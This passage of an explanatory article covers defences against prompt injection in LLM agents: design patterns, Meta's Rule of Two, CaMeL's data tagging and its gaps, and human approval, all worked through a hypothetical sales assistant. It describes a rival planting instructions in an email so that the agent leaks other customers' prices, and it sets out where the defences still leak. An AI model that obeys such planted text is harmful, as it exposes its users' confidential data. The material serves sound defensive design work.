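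Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but the measured rate took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

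The formula therefore overstates the danger to a target that resists well. But an attacker with two hundred firms to choose from can skip that target and concentrate on firms with weaker defences.

### Designs that assume the model will fail

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the view that general-purpose agents probably can't give reliable safety guarantees with current language models. It proposes more limited agents, designed so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

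Several designs apply this principle, with different costs.

| Design | How it works in the sales assistant | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one action from a fixed list, and never reads the result | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any documents, and the application allows only those calls | Change the content of a permitted call, such as the wording of an email |
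| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each email and returns only "complaint" or "no complaint", and ordinary code counts the answers | Make one email's answer wrong |
| Two models | One model plans and never reads outside text, while another reads it but has no tools | Make the extracted information wrong |

An action selector is very safe but can do little more than a menu. Planning first is more flexible. If the saleswoman asks for a summary of the hospital's email, the plan contains one search and one summary, so a planted instruction to call "find_contacts" has no effect. But if she asks the assistant to email that summary to a colleague, planted text can change what the colleague reads.

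With map-reduce, each model run reads one email and returns one of two answers, so an email with false content changes only one count out of many. The restriction to two answers is essential because free text could carry a planted instruction from the first run into the next.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, gives developers a simpler test. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

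- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, the agent should have human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers damage that doesn't involve a leak, such as deleting a customer's records.

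To apply the rule, the vendor could split the sales assistant into two sessions. One would read outside mail and write a summary, with no access to the database and no way to send anything. The other would look up accounts and send quotes, working only from the firm's own documents.

This works only if the outsider's words stay in the session that read them. If the mail session writes a summary and the quoting session reads it, a planted instruction may survive in the summary. The mail session could instead pass on a single date or one choice from a list, which leaves no room for an instruction.

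An agent with only two of the properties can still cause trouble. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send replies, but has no private data, could promise a hospital a discount that doesn't exist. The rule works best as a quick check for dangerous designs, and a design that passes still needs a review of what its remaining powers could do.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, develops the two-model design further. A fixed plan stops planted text from adding steps, but the text could still change the data that goes into a permitted step. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, explains how the original works:

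1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag, called a capability, that records its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

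For the saleswoman's original question, a simplified plan might be:

```
record = find_contacts("University Hospital")
policy = search_price_policies("renewal discount")
discount = extract(policy, "discount for this hospital")
show_to_user(discount, record.last_call)
```

The planning model wrote every line of the plan before any document was opened. If the retrieved text contains an instruction to look up other hospitals, the second model may follow it, but that model can only return a value for "discount" and cannot add a line to the plan.

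The tags matter when the plan combines values. If it builds z from x and y, then

Sources(z) = Sources(x) ∪ Sources(y)

Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

So z has every source that either value had, and only people allowed to read both values may read it. Suppose the saleswoman asks for an email to the hospital that combines the hospital's discount with the notes from the last phone call. The hospital may read its own discount, but only the firm's staff may read the notes. Only staff may therefore read the combined text, so a policy that checks readers blocks the email.

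*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses how companies could use the design, points out that an ordinary sandbox that permits email would not stop a prompt-injected model from putting sensitive data into a plausible message. CaMeL's policy can use the data's origin to distinguish a harmful email from a harmless one, even when both go through the same permitted tool.

### What CaMeL guarantees and leaves open

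If the tags, policies and interpreter are correct, text from a document cannot determine which tools run, and data cannot reach a recipient the policies exclude. This guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, so repeatedly rewording an email doesn't help an attacker.

According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for describing agents, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES both have strong reported results on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injection attacks. FIDES tracks how information flows between models and tools.

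This protection adds delay and expense because reading untrusted text takes a separate run of the second model. Someone must also write and maintain policies for the tools. The planning model can't read the documents, so it can't diagnose a plan that fails because the hospital's email has an unexpected format.

CaMeL doesn't detect false information, such as a customer's email claiming that university hospitals get 40% off. A policy could use the tags to require that every discount come from the approved price lists, but it would fail if somebody had saved the email among those lists.

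CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If the saleswoman pastes the hospital's email into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it, the planning model treats the email's text as part of her request.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a subtler leak. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "no", then changes it to "yes" if the hospital's confidential discount is above 30%. Otherwise the flag stays "no", and CaMeL doesn't mark it as depending on the discount, yet anyone who reads it learns that the discount is at most 30%. Most such systems tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run. Planted text can't add more of these tests to the plan, so the main danger is that the plan for an honest request happens to contain them.

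Using Python also makes it harder to prove, before a plan runs, that it won't leak anything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* explains that a Python variable can change type while a program runs, and that an error can send the program down a different path.

### Successors and use in products

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A developer could require, for example, that no quote goes out before a manager approves it. The design aims to check the plan against such rules before the first tool call. The rules can also require that something eventually happens, such as a customer receiving a reply, a property called liveness.

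*The LLMbda Calculus* criticises CaMeL and FIDES as too rigid because they build in a fixed division between two models. It also warns that designers often relax the guarantees of such systems to keep them usable, and says reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. In the sales assistant, one such exception could be a rule that lets staff release phone notes to a customer. If the vendor applied that rule automatically, it would reopen the leak that the tags had closed.

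*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Its benchmark divides the tools among the agents and compares three arrangements: no CaMeL, a separate CaMeL for each agent, and one CaMeL covering all of them. The comparison matters because one agent's answer becomes another's input, and if the tags are lost on the way, the second agent may treat an outsider's text as the first agent's.

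No company appears to have announced a product that runs on CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that it suits companies that can't retrain the models they rent, because it is built around the model and doesn't change it. The sales assistant's vendor fits that description well, but the argument is still a proposal, and success on a benchmark doesn't show how often CaMeL would refuse real users' requests. PYMNTS lists FIDES among Microsoft's defences without saying which products use it.

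### The sales assistant rebuilt

Suppose the vendor rebuilds the assistant on CaMeL's model and writes three policies: any discount shown on screen must come from the approved price lists, emails may go only to addresses from the customer database or the user, and outside text may not supply a web address. The assistant also displays its answers as plain text.

| The saleswoman's request | Result |
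|---|---|
| "What discount can I offer the university hospital, and when did we last speak to them?" | Works as before |
| "Summarise the hospital's latest email." | Works, though the summary may repeat a false claim |
| "Email the hospital its renewal discount." | Works, because the address and the discount both come from permitted sources |
| "Send the quote to the new buyer named in their email." | Stops, because an outsider supplied the address |
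| "Read their email and do whatever they need." | Fails, because the email would have to supply the plan |
| "Open their tender page and follow the links that look useful." | Fails, because the page would choose the addresses |

The rival's attack now fails at an early step. When the saleswoman asks about the discount, the plan searches only the price policies, so the filed email isn't retrieved. If she asks for a summary of that email, the second model may follow the planted instructions and write a misleading summary. But it can't call "find_contacts", and its input doesn't include the other hospitals' prices.

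She can recover some of the lost requests by doing one step herself. If she reads the email and types the new buyer's address into her request, the policy allows it because the address comes from her. This takes a few seconds and gives her a chance to notice that the address belongs to a rival. The open-ended requests are harder to recover, because she wanted the assistant to read the email and decide what to do so that she wouldn't have to.

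The vendor could keep the original assistant for internal documents and use the stricter one whenever outside text is involved. Staff would then have to understand why a request that works with internal documents can fail when the relevant document comes from a customer.

### Asking a person to approve

Many designs require human approval when a task needs a forbidden combination. For example, the assistant could draft the email to the new buyer, show it to the saleswoman and wait for her to click "Send".

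The available evidence suggests that people check such requests poorly. Paid testers in the Anthropic study that Willison cites had a refusal rate of 13.6%. If the freezer firm's staff did no better, approval would stop about one attack in seven. By comparison, probes stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Fable 5.1. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, and employees protecting their own customers may take more care than paid testers. The study also doesn't show whether people become less careful after months of checking requests.

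Software already makes some of these decisions in place of users. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code. This removes the problem of tired users but again relies on a filter that an attacker can study.

Approval probably works better when requests are rare and include a fact the user can judge. The prompt "Allow the assistant to use email?" gives the saleswoman no such fact. With CaMeL's tags, the application could ask, "This address came from an email sent by someone outside the company. Send the quote there?" She can answer that by calling the hospital.

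Some attacks show no visible sign to the person approving an agent's actions. For example, a false discount of 12% looks as plausible as a true one of 10%. The Rule of Two allows a supervised agent to have all three of the properties it restricts, so adding a weak approval step can make a forbidden design appear to comply.

### Why products keep the combination

Many assistants are useful because of the same combination of abilities that makes them dangerous. A customer buys an email assistant to read messages from strangers, find answers in private files and send replies. If the developer removes any of these abilities, the customer has to do that part of the work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* proposes designs that deliberately restrict what an agent can do, but notes that developers typically aim for general-purpose agents.

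Keeping the combination can be reasonable if the success rate is low enough. Suppose planted text reaches the original sales assistant 2,000 times a year and each success costs a client firm $50,000. At a success rate of 0.1%, the vendor could expect two successes a year, costing its two hundred clients $100,000 in total. That averages $500 per client, which many firms would pay for an assistant that handles their email.

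The stronger attacker succeeds 12.8% of the time against Fable 5.1 with probes. At that rate, the same calculation gives 256 successes and a loss of $64,000 per client, which hardly any firm would accept. The choice therefore depends on whether real attackers will resemble the fixed attacks or the adaptive ones, and this can change after the product is on sale.

The vendor also doesn't bear most of the loss, because the stolen prices belong to its clients. Each refused request annoys a user the same day, while a theft may never be discovered. A competitor that still allows open-ended requests will have a more impressive demonstration.

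Buyers could correct for this if they could compare risks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack rates by environment type, number of attempts and use of safeguards, and presented this as a measure security teams could use. Such figures describe the model, so to judge the sales assistant, the freezer firm would also need to know which tools the vendor has connected, whose text reaches them, and what the application does when the model makes a mistake.
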